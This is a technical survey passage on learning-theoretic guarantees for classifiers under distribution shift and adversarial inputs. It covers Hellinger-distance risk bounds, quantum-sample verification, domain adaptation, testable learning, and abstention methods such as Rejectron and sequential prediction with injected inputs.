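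Photographs may well have structure that makes their scores learnable. Song reviews a proof that learning scores can take exponentially many examples in the dimension, even for fairly well-behaved distributions, along with several cases where this can be avoided. If the data lie on a low-dimensional flat subspace, the number of examples need not grow exponentially with the full dimension. For mixtures of two spherical Gaussians, a small network can learn the scores from few examples and with little computation.

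However, low-dimensional structure makes closeness in Hellinger distance harder to achieve. If D lies exactly on a plane and the model's plane has a slightly different tilt, the planes meet in at most a line, which has probability zero under both distributions, so the distance is 1. Stopping the reverse process slightly early lets recent theorems avoid some of the technical conditions, but the model then approximates D with a little noise added, and for data on a plane this noisy distribution is also at distance 1 from D. Storing inputs with limited precision helps, because a tilt much smaller than the rounding step changes few inputs. Also, d_H can be as large as the square root of the total variation distance, so a guarantee in total variation has to reach 0.0025 to ensure η = 0.05.

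### Is it harder than learning to classify?

The pseudorandom construction gives a task in which the labels are easy to learn but the distribution is hard to learn. The inputs are the 200-bit strings (x, f(x)), and the correct label is the first bit. If the learner knows only that the label copies one of the 200 bits, then 830 examples are enough for a standard risk of 1% with 95% confidence, by the standard bound for a finite class. Yet as n grows, every efficient learner's generative model is at distance nearly 1 from D.

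Generating inputs can also be easy when classifying them is hard. If the inputs are uniformly random and their labels come from a pseudorandom function, coin flips generate the inputs perfectly, but no efficient learner can predict the labels noticeably better than by guessing. These two tasks support Barooti and colleagues' statement that generative modelling and classification are not comparable in general.

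*Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* (Xiao, 2010) shows that an algorithm that could learn generators for all small circuits could also be used to learn all small classifiers, provided that an efficient circuit can produce the inputs. For particular classes, though, either generating or classifying can be harder to learn. The method is to learn a circuit that generates labelled examples, then run it backwards from a new input to help predict the label. This is possible because an algorithm that could learn all small generators would also break every pseudorandom function, which would give a way to run any small circuit backwards.

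Xiao also gave evidence that this doesn't extend to inputs that no efficient circuit can produce. Ordinary learning theory requires learners to handle such inputs too, which *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) calls "arguably an overly stringent requirement." The reduction loses nothing by excluding them, because it already requires an efficient circuit that approximately produces D.

Barooti and colleagues argue that needing more examples than ordinary learning may be unavoidable, because learning with an adversary is harder. The 200-bit task shows that it isn't always harder. Once the learner finds the right bit, its classifier is correct on every string, so no adversary can cause an error under the 2021 definition of risk. The protocol would still reject honest provers about as often as random ones, because the verifier can't learn the generative model. Robustness can therefore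 be far easier than the two problems it reduces to.

### A sampler is not enough

Even a perfect sampler may be useless to the verifier because its random seed stays entangled with the output. Aharonov and Ta-Shma call the task of finding a circuit that prepares the state without the entangled seed "circuit quantum sampling".

Their graph example shows why a general method would be powerful. It compares the quantum sample of all relabellings of one graph with the corresponding state for a second graph. If the graphs are the same up to relabelling, the states are identical and always pass the verifier's swap test. Otherwise, the states have no graph in common and pass half the time. Anyone who could prepare these states could therefore repeat the test to tell whether the graphs match. Aharonov and Ta-Shma also noted that a general method could not treat the sampler as a black box, because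 of an earlier result about quantum computers and statistical zero knowledge.

When the data lie on a thin surface, the same difficulty rules out adding a little noise to D to give the model an easier target. An honest prover can add random noise to |ψ_D⟩, but unless it can erase the noise bits, they stay entangled with the result. With the noise bits still entangled, the prover's state would behave like a random choice among shifted copies of |ψ_D⟩ and could fail many tests.

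Grover and Rudolph's qubit-by-qubit method avoids leftover bits by never using a random seed. It needs spare qubits to calculate each conditional probability, but the computer resets them to 0 after each rotation by reversing the calculation.

*A Rigorous and Self-Contained Proof of the Grover-Rudolph State Preparation Algorithm* (2026) works through an example in which three qubits encode which eighth of the interval from 0 to 1 a number lies in. The density rises in a straight line to a peak at 1/2 and then falls again. The first qubit assigns probability 1/2 to each half. Within the left half, the second qubit assigns probability 3/4 to the quarter next to the peak. Within that quarter, the third assigns probability 7/12 to the eighth next to the peak. Multiplying these gives the correct probability for that eighth, ½ · ¾ · 7/12 ≈ 0.219. In a simulated run, its frequency was 0.240, the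 largest deviation among the eight.

Computing conditional probabilities is a stronger requirement than sampling. Kearns and colleagues studied circuits in which each output bit is the OR of at most k hidden random bits, and different outputs may share hidden bits. An output that depends on three hidden bits is 0 one time in eight, so how often an output is 0 shows how many hidden bits it depends on. In the same way, the OR of several outputs shows how many hidden bits they depend on together, and therefore how many they share. For small k, an efficient learner can reconstruct the whole circuit and sample from D exactly. But even for k = 3, computing the probability of a given output can be as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. This probability is the product of each bit's conditional probability given the earlier bits, so the conditional probabilities must be hard to compute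 too.

Probabilities of complete strings aren't enough either. *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* (Naor) gives a class of distributions for which an efficient learner can produce an evaluator but not a generator. A learner that had each bit's conditional probability given the earlier bits could generate samples one bit at a time, so an efficient learner can't learn those probabilities for this class.

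A verifier who relies on this method therefore faces stronger hardness results than one who only needs samples. Kearns and colleagues proved that evaluators are hard to learn even for small probabilistic finite automata, machines with a few internal states that output one random bit per step, whereas they could prove hardness for generators only in the case of general circuits. In their automaton example, all bits but the last are random, and the last is the parity of an unknown subset of the others, flipped with some fixed probability. A model that gives the last bit's probability correctly would predict noisy parities, which researchers believe no efficient algorithm can learn. If the flip probability is 10%, a model that treats the last bit as a fair coin is at distance 0.32 from D, so predicting this one bit badly is enough to miss η = 0.05.

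Aharonov and Ta-Shma showed another way to prepare quantum samples, using certain slowly changing sequences of random walks that lead from a simple distribution to the desired one. Their examples include the quantum samples of all perfect matchings in a bipartite graph and of the grid points in some high-dimensional convex shapes. A diffusion model also moves gradually from a simple distribution to a complicated one, but their theorem requires the walks to have specific mathematical properties that a trained network's reverse process may not have.

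## How hard is it to tolerate distribution shift?

How hard it is to tolerate distribution shift depends on how you measure the shift. The reduction needs a classifier whose risk stays low under every distribution within a small Hellinger distance h of the true distribution D. In the running example with η = 0.05, h is 0.137. Every accurate classifier tolerates such shifts to some degree. The shifts that small perturbations cause, and many ordinary changes in the world, are much harder to tolerate.

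### Every accurate classifier has some tolerance

Let r be a classifier's standard risk and r′ its risk under a shifted distribution D′. Each input either lands in the error set or doesn't, so we can treat it as a coin toss that comes up heads with probability r under D and r′ under D′. Merging outcomes in this way can't increase the Hellinger distance, so the two coins are also within h of each other:

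(√r′ − √r)² + (√(1 − r′) − √(1 − r))² ≤ 2h².

The second square is never negative, so we can drop it and solve for r′:

r′ ≤ (√r + √2 · h)².

With r = 0.01 and h = 0.137, the bound is (0.1 + 0.194)², or about 0.086. Total variation distance gave a much weaker bound, 0.01 + 0.194 ≈ 0.20, because the amount it adds doesn't depend on how rare the errors were originally.

| Standard risk r | Largest risk at h = 0.137 | Largest risk at h = 0.0137 |
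|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 11.3% |
| 1% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.26% |
| 0.01% | 4.2% | 0.086% |
| 0 | 3.8% | 0.038% |

The bound is useful when r is at least around h², which is 0.019 in the first column of results. When r is far below h², 2h² makes up most of the bound, so making the classifier more accurate hardly lowers it. For example, a classifier that errs on one in 10,000 inputs could err on one in 24 after the shift.

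Fixing this takes a smaller h, which requires a better generative model. To guarantee that the risk at most doubles, h must be no more than about 0.29√r. For r = 1% this means h = 0.029, and since h is about 2.7η, the model error η can be at most about 0.011. The swap-test protocol would then need about 170,000 tests instead of 7,800. For r = 0.01%, η would have to be about 0.0011, and the protocol would need about 17 million tests.

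Tolerating distribution shift, the second problem in the reduction, is mostly ordinary learning. Anyone who can train an accurate classifier and a good enough generative model gets this tolerance from the formula, without a special training method.

### Training for the worst case returns the ordinary classifier

A special training method couldn't do much better. An adversary can multiply the probability of every error by the same factor and shrink all other probabilities to compensate. The distance between D and D′ then equals the distance between the two coins, so the adversary can raise the risk to the true maximum, which is 8.4% for r = 1% and h = 0.137. This works against any classifier with a 1% risk.

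This matters for the 2023 theorem for a verifier without a quantum computer, which assumes that the classifier's risk grows by at most a constant factor within a distance of order η^(1/4). A classifier whose risk is above zero but far below √η can't satisfy this assumption, however it is trained. At η = 0.05, √η is about 0.22. For a classifier with a 1% risk to satisfy the assumption, η would have to be around 0.0001, ignoring constants.

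*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves a general result of this kind. In distributionally robust optimisation, the learner minimises its worst-case loss over all distributions within some distance of the training distribution. The theorem covers distances called f-divergences, which include the KL divergence and the squared Hellinger distance. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, a classifier with a lower ordinary risk also has a lower worst-case risk, as long as the worst-case risk is below 100%. Minimising either risk therefore gives the same classifier.

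In practice, learners minimise a smooth substitute for the number of errors, such as the logistic loss. For classifiers with a single real-valued output, Hu and colleagues showed that the robust method then behaves like ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. The learner becomes more sensitive to outliers, and training still favours the best classifier for the original distribution. In their experiments with linear classifiers, the robust method had a higher average test error than ordinary training on all eight data sets.

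The theorem excludes distributions that contain inputs D could never produce. A prover has no such restriction, so even a classifier with zero standard risk can have a risk under shift of up to 3.7% at h = 0.137 if it errs on some inputs outside D. A classifier with no errors anywhere would have zero risk. In this special case, correct behaviour on inputs outside D can therefore reduce the risk under shift without changing the standard risk.

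### Small perturbations are a different kind of shift

An adversary who perturbs inputs also changes their distribution, and the natural way to measure the limit on such an adversary is the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which comes from optimal transport. If we think of each distribution as a pile of earth, this is the smallest distance δ for which we can turn one pile into the other without moving any of the earth further than δ. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) points out that only the longest move counts, and the amount of probability moved is irrelevant. Hellinger distance describes the limit poorly because it depends on how much probability changes and ignores how far apart the inputs are.

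In *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, Pydi and Jog (2019) proved that the highest risk an adversary can cause by moving each input by at most ε equals the highest risk over all distributions within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of the data distribution, where the distance is measured separately for the inputs of each label.

One half of the proof is easy. If an adversary moves every input by at most ε, we can pair each input with its moved version, so the new distribution is within distance ε of the original. For the other half, take any distribution within distance ε. By definition, we can pair its inputs with the original ones so that the largest gap is as close to ε as we like. Pydi and Jog show that these pairings have a limit in which no gap exceeds ε. This limit gives the adversary a strategy because it specifies where to move each input, possibly at random.

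Pydi and Jog keep the labels separate because their definition of risk requires the classifier to give the original input's label. Under the error-set definition in the 2021 reduction, only where an input lands matters, and the same argument applies to D as a whole. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) addresses a technical gap in the usual formulas. Expanding a set by ε can produce a set with no well-defined probability, even if the original set had one. The paper identifies conditions under which the formulas make sense and the different definitions agree.

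The other Wasserstein distances limit an average of the distances moved, so a few inputs can move a long way. The adversary is then at least as strong as one who moves every input by at most ε. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes a common version in which the adversary may move a training example any distance but incurs a penalty for that distance. Minimising this kind of worst-case loss closely resembles adversarial training.

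With these distances, unlike Hellinger distance, worst-case risk depends on where a classifier's errors are. Let D be uniform between 0 and 1. One classifier errs on a single interval of length 0.01, and another errs on 100 evenly spaced intervals of length 0.0001. Both have a standard risk of 1% and a worst-case risk of 8.4% at Hellinger distance 0.137. But if an adversary can move inputs by 0.005, the first classifier's risk is 2% and the second's is 100%. Robust training can therefore make a large difference against perturbations, and the hardness results for robust learning concern this problem.

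### Is the reduction's shift problem really easier?

Barooti and colleagues say it is, because perturbation attacks usually cause a large shift in Hellinger distance, which the swap tests detect.

A Gaussian example shows how large the shift can be. Take 3,072 independent coordinates, one for each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image, with a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The adversary adds 8/255 to every coordinate. For two Gaussians with standard deviation σ whose means differ by a, the overlap is e^(−a²/(8σ²)), and the overlaps of independent coordinates multiply. Therefore

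d_H² = 1 − exp(−3,072 · (8/255)² / (8 · 0.25²)) ≈ 0.998.

The two distributions barely overlap, although each coordinate moved by only an eighth of its standard deviation. A prover who sent the quantum sample of the altered distribution would pass only slightly more than half the swap tests. An adversary who shifts all the coordinates equally can move them by at most 0.45 of a colour step, instead of 8, if the altered distribution is to stay within 0.137 of D.

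The risk bound supports the claim without any assumption about the data. Any attack that raises a classifier's risk from 1% to more than 8.6% must move the distribution more than 0.137 from D. Ordinary training is enough for this guarantee, whereas robustness to perturbations can take many more examples or an infeasible amount of computation.

Although the new problem is "easier", a classifier robust to perturbations wouldn't automatically solve it, since a prover can still put up to 3.7% of the probability on inputs far from anything in D. That may be far too much for a system that must never make a certain mistake.

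The reduction moves most of the difficulty from the classifier to the generative model. Tolerating distribution shift is easier only because the swap tests have already excluded the difficult shifts, and those tests need the generative model. They are as sensitive to errors in the model as they are to the adversary. In the Gaussian example with η = 0.05, if the model's average is off by the same amount in every coordinate, that amount can be at most 0.16 of a colour step.

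### Ordinary changes can be too large for the protocol

The input distribution can also change without an adversary. If an ageing camera makes every colour value one step brighter, the Hellinger distance in the Gaussian example is 0.30. An honest prover with this camera would pass only 91.4% of the tests, below the 99.5% threshold, so the verifier would reject it. Lowering the threshold to accept this camera would weaken the guarantee, because at h = 0.30 a risk of 1% can rise to 27%. The reduction therefore doesn't tolerate a move from summer to winter photographs unless the verifier retrains its model.

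Hu and colleagues measured how much a fairly simple change can matter. They trained linear classifiers and calculated the worst test error if the classes became more or less frequent, within a KL divergence of 0.5. They also tested a structured version of robust optimisation. The user sorts the training data into groups, such as classes or places of collection, and the classifier is trained to be robust only to changes in the groups' frequencies. Because the adversary can no longer pick out individual errors, the structured method doesn't simply return the ordinary classifier.

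| Data set | Training | Usual error | Worst error when class frequencies change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | Ordinary | 15.3% | 30.4% |
| | Unstructured robust | 15.4% | 30.4% |
| | Structured robust | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| Letter recognition | Ordinary | 14.3% | 36.6% |
| | Unstructured robust | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| | Structured robust | 19.3% | 22.5% |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 10.0% | 14.4% |
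| | Unstructured robust | 11.5% | 15.9% |
| | Structured robust | 12.7% | 13.8% |

The structured method gave up a few points of usual accuracy and greatly reduced the worst error on the first two data sets. It helped only a little on MNIST and not at all on a data set of satellite images. These results are averages over 50 random splits of each data set, so chance is unlikely to explain the large differences. But the test used exactly the kind of shift that the method trained for, and the user has to know the relevant groups beforehand.

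The risk bound implies that a rise from 14.3% to 36.6% on the letters requires a Hellinger distance of at least 0.18. So even a change in how often each letter occurs can be a larger shift than the protocol tolerates.

Large neural networks make preparing for the worst group harder. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks* reports that the method fails when simply applied to a network that can fit its training data perfectly. Such a network has almost no training loss on any group, so the method has little left to improve. The network's poor results on some groups appear only on new examples.

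### What can a learner infer from unlabelled data?

For larger shifts, researchers usually assume that the learner has some information about the new distribution. In domain adaptation, it receives labelled examples from D, the source, and unlabelled examples from D′, the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the standard bound. For any classifier f in a class H,

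target risk of f ≤ source risk of f + ½d + λ,

plus an allowance for estimating d from finite samples.

The quantity d measures only the shift that matters to the class H. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some set of inputs, and ½d is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ assign to any such set. It is never larger than the total variation distance and can be much smaller. For example, if H is the class of thresholds on a line, the sets of disagreement are intervals. Suppose D is uniform over 100 points on the line and D′ is uniform over 100 other points that alternate with them. The total variation distance is 1, but no interval's probability differs by more than 0.01, so ½d is 0.01.

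The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source risk and target risk that any single classifier in H achieves. It is small if some classifier in H has low risk on both distributions. The learner can't measure λ without labels from the target distribution.

To prove the bound, let f* be the classifier that achieves λ. The target risk of f is at most the target risk of f* plus the rate at which f and f* disagree on the target. That rate is at most ½d higher than their disagreement rate on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them errs, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source risks. The target risk of f is therefore at most its source risk plus ½d plus λ, since λ is the sum of the source and target risks of f*.

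Unlike the total variation distance, d can be estimated from a reasonable number of unlabelled examples if H has finite VC dimension. For VC dimension 1 and 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling error is about 19 percentage points with 10,000 examples from each distribution and 2.3 points with a million. One way to estimate this kind of distance is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more errors the best such classifier makes, the smaller the distance. Finding the best one is computationally intractable for most classes, so Ben-David and colleagues used an approximation in their experiments.

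### Impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a cleverer learner can't, in general, avoid the terms d and λ, even when every input keeps its correct label.

One of their examples uses alternating points like those above. Suppose the 100 source points all have label 0 and the 100 target points all have label 1. One threshold classifies the source perfectly, and another classifies the target perfectly. This is a covariate shift because no input occurs in both distributions, so none changes its label. The distance ½d is only 0.01, but a threshold classifier that assigns 1 to inputs below its cut-off and fits the source perfectly gets at least 99% of the target wrong. The bound reflects this error through λ, which is 0.99.

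The learner would have received the same data if the target points all had label 0 instead, so no algorithm could have distinguished the two cases. A small ½d is therefore not enough.

A small λ isn't enough either. Let the source be uniform between 0 and 0.1, where every label is 1, and the target uniform between 0.9 and 1. The true cut-off could be 0.5, which makes all the target labels 0, or above 1, which makes them all 1. In both cases some threshold classifies both distributions perfectly, so λ is zero. The learner sees the same data in both cases, so its target risk must be at least 50% in one of them.

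A popular remedy is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the target inputs. Ben-David and colleagues constructed pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner. In each pair, this reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and makes it much worse on the other.

Assuming that labels don't change helps little with inputs the learner has never seen labelled, and in a large space the source and target samples rarely share an input. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that the total number of examples needed, labelled and unlabelled, can grow without limit as the space grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related. In some settings, though, most of these examples can be unlabelled ones from the target, and the learner needs only the usual number of labelled examples for the class's VC dimension.

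Labelled target examples help more directly, because a learner can minimise a weighted average of its source and target errors, with weight α on the target error. The bias from using source data then falls from ½d + λ to (1 − α)(½d + λ), but a large α makes the result depend heavily on a few target examples.

The reduction's protocol avoids these impossibility results by keeping D′ close to D in Hellinger distance. For example, the swap tests would expose the alternating points.

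### Shifts described by transformations

Even if we can't assume that the target distribution is close to D, we may know what form the shift takes. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe) describes shifts by a set of transformations, such as all rotations of an image. Each transformation applied to D gives one possible target distribution, and the goal is to learn a classifier that does well on all of them.

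The obvious method is to choose the classifier whose worst error over all transformations is lowest on the training examples. This gets within ε of the best possible worst-case risk with a number of examples proportional to

(v + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where v is the VC dimension of the class of all classifiers that first transform an input and then classify it. In the worst case v can be far larger than the VC dimension d of the original class. There are classes with d = 1 for which v is as large as we like, and a learner restricted to the class needs a number of examples proportional to v.

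For linear transformations, such as rotating or masking an image, v is at most d if every classifier in the class starts with an arbitrary linear map, as a fully connected neural network does. A linear map followed by another is still a linear map, so the transformed classifiers already belong to the class. Tolerating all these transformations then takes no more examples than the usual bound for ordinary learning requires.

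Finding the classifier is a separate problem. Montasser and colleagues give a procedure for a finite set of transformations. It calls an ordinary learner repeatedly and, after each call, gives more weight to the transformations on which the latest classifier did badly. With 1,000 transformations and ε = 0.05, their bound is about 22,000 calls.

Preparing for too many transformations can lead to a worse classifier. In one example from Montasser and colleagues, a classifier has an error of 1% under two transformations and 49% under a third, while another has 49% under all three. The two have the same worst-case error, so the method may return the second. The paper therefore also proposes a method that seeks a low error on as many transformations as possible.

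An adversary in this model has to choose a transformation before seeing the inputs. This covers some real attacks, such as a printed patch that fools a classifier in any scene. But the guarantee doesn't cover the usual adversary, which picks a different change for each input.

### Testing the new inputs first

A learner who knows nothing about the shift can instead check whether its classifier will work on the target and refuse if it can't tell. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, made this precise. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, and either rejects the whole test distribution or outputs a classifier. The definition has two conditions, much like those of the quantum protocol:

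- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, its classifier has a risk of at most ε on the test distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **Completeness:** if the test inputs come from D, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

All of this works with ordinary data. This is consistent with the argument that nobody can certify ordinary strings efficiently, because the learner certifies only its own classifier's risk, not the whole distribution. That argument relied on an error set that looks random to the verifier, but here the true labelling rule belongs to a known class of simple rules, so the errors follow a pattern the learner can test for.

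The main method compares moments, which are averages of products of up to k coordinates. If the test inputs' moments differ noticeably from those of D, the learner rejects. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and classifies each input by the polynomial's sign. For 100-bit strings, the learner must check 5,050 moments for k = 2 and about 4.1 million for k = 4.

The method works for rules that lie between two polynomials of degree k that are close on average under D. The squared difference between two such polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments of degree up to 2k. If the test distribution matches D on these moments, polynomials that are close under D are also close under the test distribution, and the fitted polynomial remains accurate there.

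Halfspaces, which label inputs according to the side of a flat boundary they fall on, allow a faster method. If the boundary passes through the origin, the learner can estimate its direction very precisely. Only inputs in a thin wedge around the estimated boundary then have doubtful labels, so the learner checks that few test inputs fall there. For general halfspaces and Gaussian training data in d dimensions, Klivans and colleagues combine this check with moment comparison and get a running time of d^(O(log 1/ε)). Comparing moments alone would take at least about d^(1/ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

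These algorithms assume nothing about the test distribution, but they need a simple training distribution, such as a Gaussian or uniformly random bits, and photographs follow neither. Some classes are also much harder to learn in this way than in the ordinary way, such as monotone rules on d bits, where changing a 0 to a 1 never changes the label from 1 to 0. Ordinary learning of these rules on uniform bits takes time around 2^(√d) for a fixed error, while any learner that meets the two conditions above needs time exponential in d.

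If no rule in the class fits both distributions perfectly, the algorithms guarantee a risk of at most a constant times λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues proved that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that known hardness results for learning with imperfect labels don't carry over to this definition, because they apply only to learners that must get within ε of the best possible risk. The paper proposes a stricter definition to which those results do carry over.

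The learner also has to accept or reject the test distribution as a whole, so an adversary who controls only some of the inputs may be able to make it reject the rest too. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) contrasts such learners with ones that can reject individual inputs.

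## What can a classical learner guarantee if it may abstain?

The learners of Klivans and colleagues accept or reject a whole test distribution. A learner that can abstain from labelling individual inputs can give guarantees against arbitrary inputs, without needing a perturbation set or quantum states. As with those learners, the guarantees cover only the learner's answers, not where the inputs came from.

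### Abstaining after seeing the test inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first guarantee of this kind for every class of finite VC dimension. The learner trains a classifier f on n labelled examples from the true distribution D. An adversary then takes n test inputs drawn from D and replaces as many as it likes with any inputs it chooses. The adversary knows f, the training data and the learner's algorithm. The learner then sees all the test inputs at once, without labels, and decides where to abstain.

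The learner has to keep two numbers low: the share of test inputs it labels wrongly, and the share of the original test inputs, before the adversary's changes, on which it would abstain. No learner can limit how often it abstains on the adversary's inputs. If D always produces the same input, for example, the learner has to abstain on all others.

The learner also has to see the test inputs before deciding where to abstain. A learner that fixes this in advance probably still labels some input wrongly, and the adversary can send that input n times. Seeing the inputs together is realistic for some tasks, such as checking a day's uploads for explicit images.

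The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Train f so that it fits all the training examples.
2. Search the class for a classifier c that agrees with f on every training example and disagrees with f on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, abstain wherever c and f disagree, and go back to step 2.
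4. Otherwise stop, and label everything that remains with f.

An ordinary learner that minimises mistakes can do the search in step 2. Rejectron trains it on the training examples, with f's labels and a very large weight, and on the remaining test inputs, with the opposite of f's labels.

Suppose the correct label is 1 inside an unknown interval on a line and 0 outside it. All 1,000 training examples have label 0, so f always predicts 0, but the interval could still lie in any gap between neighbouring training examples. The adversary knows which gap and replaces 100 of the 1,000 test inputs with points inside the interval. With ε = 5%, Rejectron identifies this gap as the one with the most test inputs and abstains there. The next fullest gap has only about ten test inputs, so Rejectron stops. It makes no errors, and because a typical gap has only about 0.1% of D's probability, it abstains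 on about one ordinary input.

A more careful adversary would put only 50 inputs in the interval. Rejectron would then stop immediately and get all 50 wrong, which is the 5% the guarantee allows. The adversary could instead try to make Rejectron abstain on ordinary inputs by putting 51 test inputs in each of the 19 widest gaps, which together typically contain about 9% of D's probability.

The general proof follows the same lines. The correct labelling rule g is itself a member of the class that fits the training data, so Rejectron can't stop while f and g disagree on more than a share ε of the remaining test inputs. As for abstentions, Rejectron never abstains on a training example, and the original test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. A region that misses all n training examples is unlikely to contain many of the original test inputs, provided the region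 is simple. It is simple here because each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. For VC dimension d, both shares are at most

√(2d · log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For intervals, guaranteeing 5% with 95% confidence takes about 25,000 labelled examples and as many test inputs.

Ordinary learning needs on the order of d/ε examples, up to a logarithmic factor, while this guarantee needs about d/ε². Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the difference is unavoidable for some classes. In their lower bound, neither D nor the test distribution depends on the learner, so the bound also applies to a learner that knows both distributions exactly. A perfect generative model of D therefore can't remove the extra factor of 1/ε.

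Imperfect labels weaken the guarantee. If the best rule in the class has an error rate of η on both distributions, no learner can guarantee that its error and abstention rates are both below √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1%.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on handwritten letters. Half of the test images were ordinary. For the other half, an adversary found one misclassified image for each of eight letters and submitted 3,000 near-copies of each, every copy with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides where to abstain without using the test images, had a 77% error rate under this attack, compared with 0.02% on ordinary letters. The simplified method trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images, and abstained on images that clearly belonged to the test set. With a suitable threshold, it made few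 errors and rarely abstained on ordinary letters. The attack was easy to detect because thousands of near-copies stand out as a group.

### Deciding one input at a time

Many systems have to respond to each input as it arrives. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, studied a stream of T inputs. In each round, the adversary either lets nature draw a clean input from D or injects an input of its choice. The learner answers 0 or 1 or abstains, and then sees the correct label. Nobody ever tells it which inputs were clean. Its error is

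(wrong answers in any round) + (abstentions on clean inputs).

The learner isn't penalised for abstaining on an injected input, so the adversary can inject as many inputs as it likes without automatically raising the error. The learner doesn't have to recognise which inputs were injected, as long as it answers them correctly or abstains.

The most cautious learner answers only when every rule that fits the labels so far gives the same answer. It never makes a mistake, and it doesn't need to know D. For thresholds on a line, it abstains between the highest input with label 1 and the lowest input with label 0. The first i clean inputs are equally likely to have arrived in any order, and only the nearest one on each side of the cut-off would fall in the gap left by the others. The i-th clean input therefore causes an abstention with probability at most 2/i, and injected inputs can only narrow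 the gap. Over T rounds, this adds up to at most about 2 log T abstentions on average, or about 28 in a million rounds.

The cautious learner does badly on intervals. Until an input with label 1 appears, any new input could lie in a tiny interval, so the learner abstains every time. A learner does much better if it answers 0 whenever a new input lies between two neighbouring inputs with label 0. This rule can be wrong only once, because the mistake reveals where the interval is. Learners for general classes must similarly risk informative mistakes.

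### Using a known distribution

If the learner knows D, it can calculate how much it would learn from a mistake. Goel and colleagues use the shattering probability ρₖ, the probability that the rules still consistent with the labels can label k fresh inputs from D in every possible way. Their algorithm starts with k = d and treats each new input as follows.

1. Calculate what ρₖ would become if the input's label were 0, and if it were 1.
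2. If both values are at least 60% of the current ρₖ, abstain.
3. Otherwise, answer with the label that would leave the larger ρₖ. A mistake then cuts ρₖ to less than 60% of its previous value.
4. Once ρₖ has fallen to T^(−k), reduce k by 1.

When k reaches 0, the learner becomes cautious and abstains wherever the label is uncertain.

For thresholds with D uniform between 0 and 1, ρ₁ is the length of the gap in which the cut-off may still lie. An input in the gap splits it into two parts, which can't both be 60% of the whole, so the learner always answers at first. Suppose the cut-off is 0.3 and the first input is 0.4. Label 1 would put the cut-off between 0.4 and 1, and label 0 would put it between 0 and 0.4. The learner answers 1 because that part is longer. This is wrong, and the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.4. Every mistake at least halves the gap, so after at most 20 mistakes it is shorter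 than one millionth. The learner then abstains inside it, and in a million rounds fewer than one clean input is expected to land there. Knowing D improves the total only slightly, from about 28 to about 21.

The method matters for classes where caution fails. For any class of VC dimension d, Goel and colleagues proved a bound of d² log T mistakes and 6d expected abstentions on clean inputs. Clean inputs rarely cause abstentions. Both values in step 2 can stay high only if the new input, together with k others from D, is often shattered, and this is unlikely for a clean input because ρₖ₊₁ is already tiny when the algorithm reaches level k.

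Replacing the class with a finite list of rules that approximates every member well under D may not work, because the approximation holds only under D and the adversary can inject inputs that D almost never produces. Perhaps no rule on the list then fits the labels.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, removed a factor of d. They combine all the levels into one quantity,

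Θ = 1 + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + β^d ρ_d,

and the learner abstains when both possible labels would leave more than three quarters of Θ. Each mistake therefore removes at least a quarter of it. Since Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, the number of mistakes is at most

d · log(1 + β)/log(4/3).

The new learner abstains on a clean input with probability at most 2/β, so setting β = T gives at most two expected abstentions on clean inputs over the whole stream. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the new bound on mistakes is 480, down from about 1,400. On uniform thresholds, where Θ is 1 plus β times the length of the gap, the new learner starts abstaining only when the gap is shorter than 1/T, much like the old one.

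### When the learner doesn't know D

For a learner that does not know D, Goel and colleagues had results only for classes of VC dimension 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles. For VC dimension 1, their bound on the error was proportional to √(T log T), far above log T. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) proved that the error cannot always be reduced to log T, because some classes of VC dimension 1 force an error proportional to √T.

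In their example, the inputs are the nodes of a tree. Each rule gives label 1 to the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf, and 0 to all other nodes. With a million rounds, each node has 1,000 children, and the rounds form 1,000 blocks of 1,000. The inputs in each block are random children of one node on the correct rule's path, and each block uses the next node down that path. Exactly one of the node's 1,000 children is also on the path. One block, chosen at random, is clean, and the adversary injects all the others.

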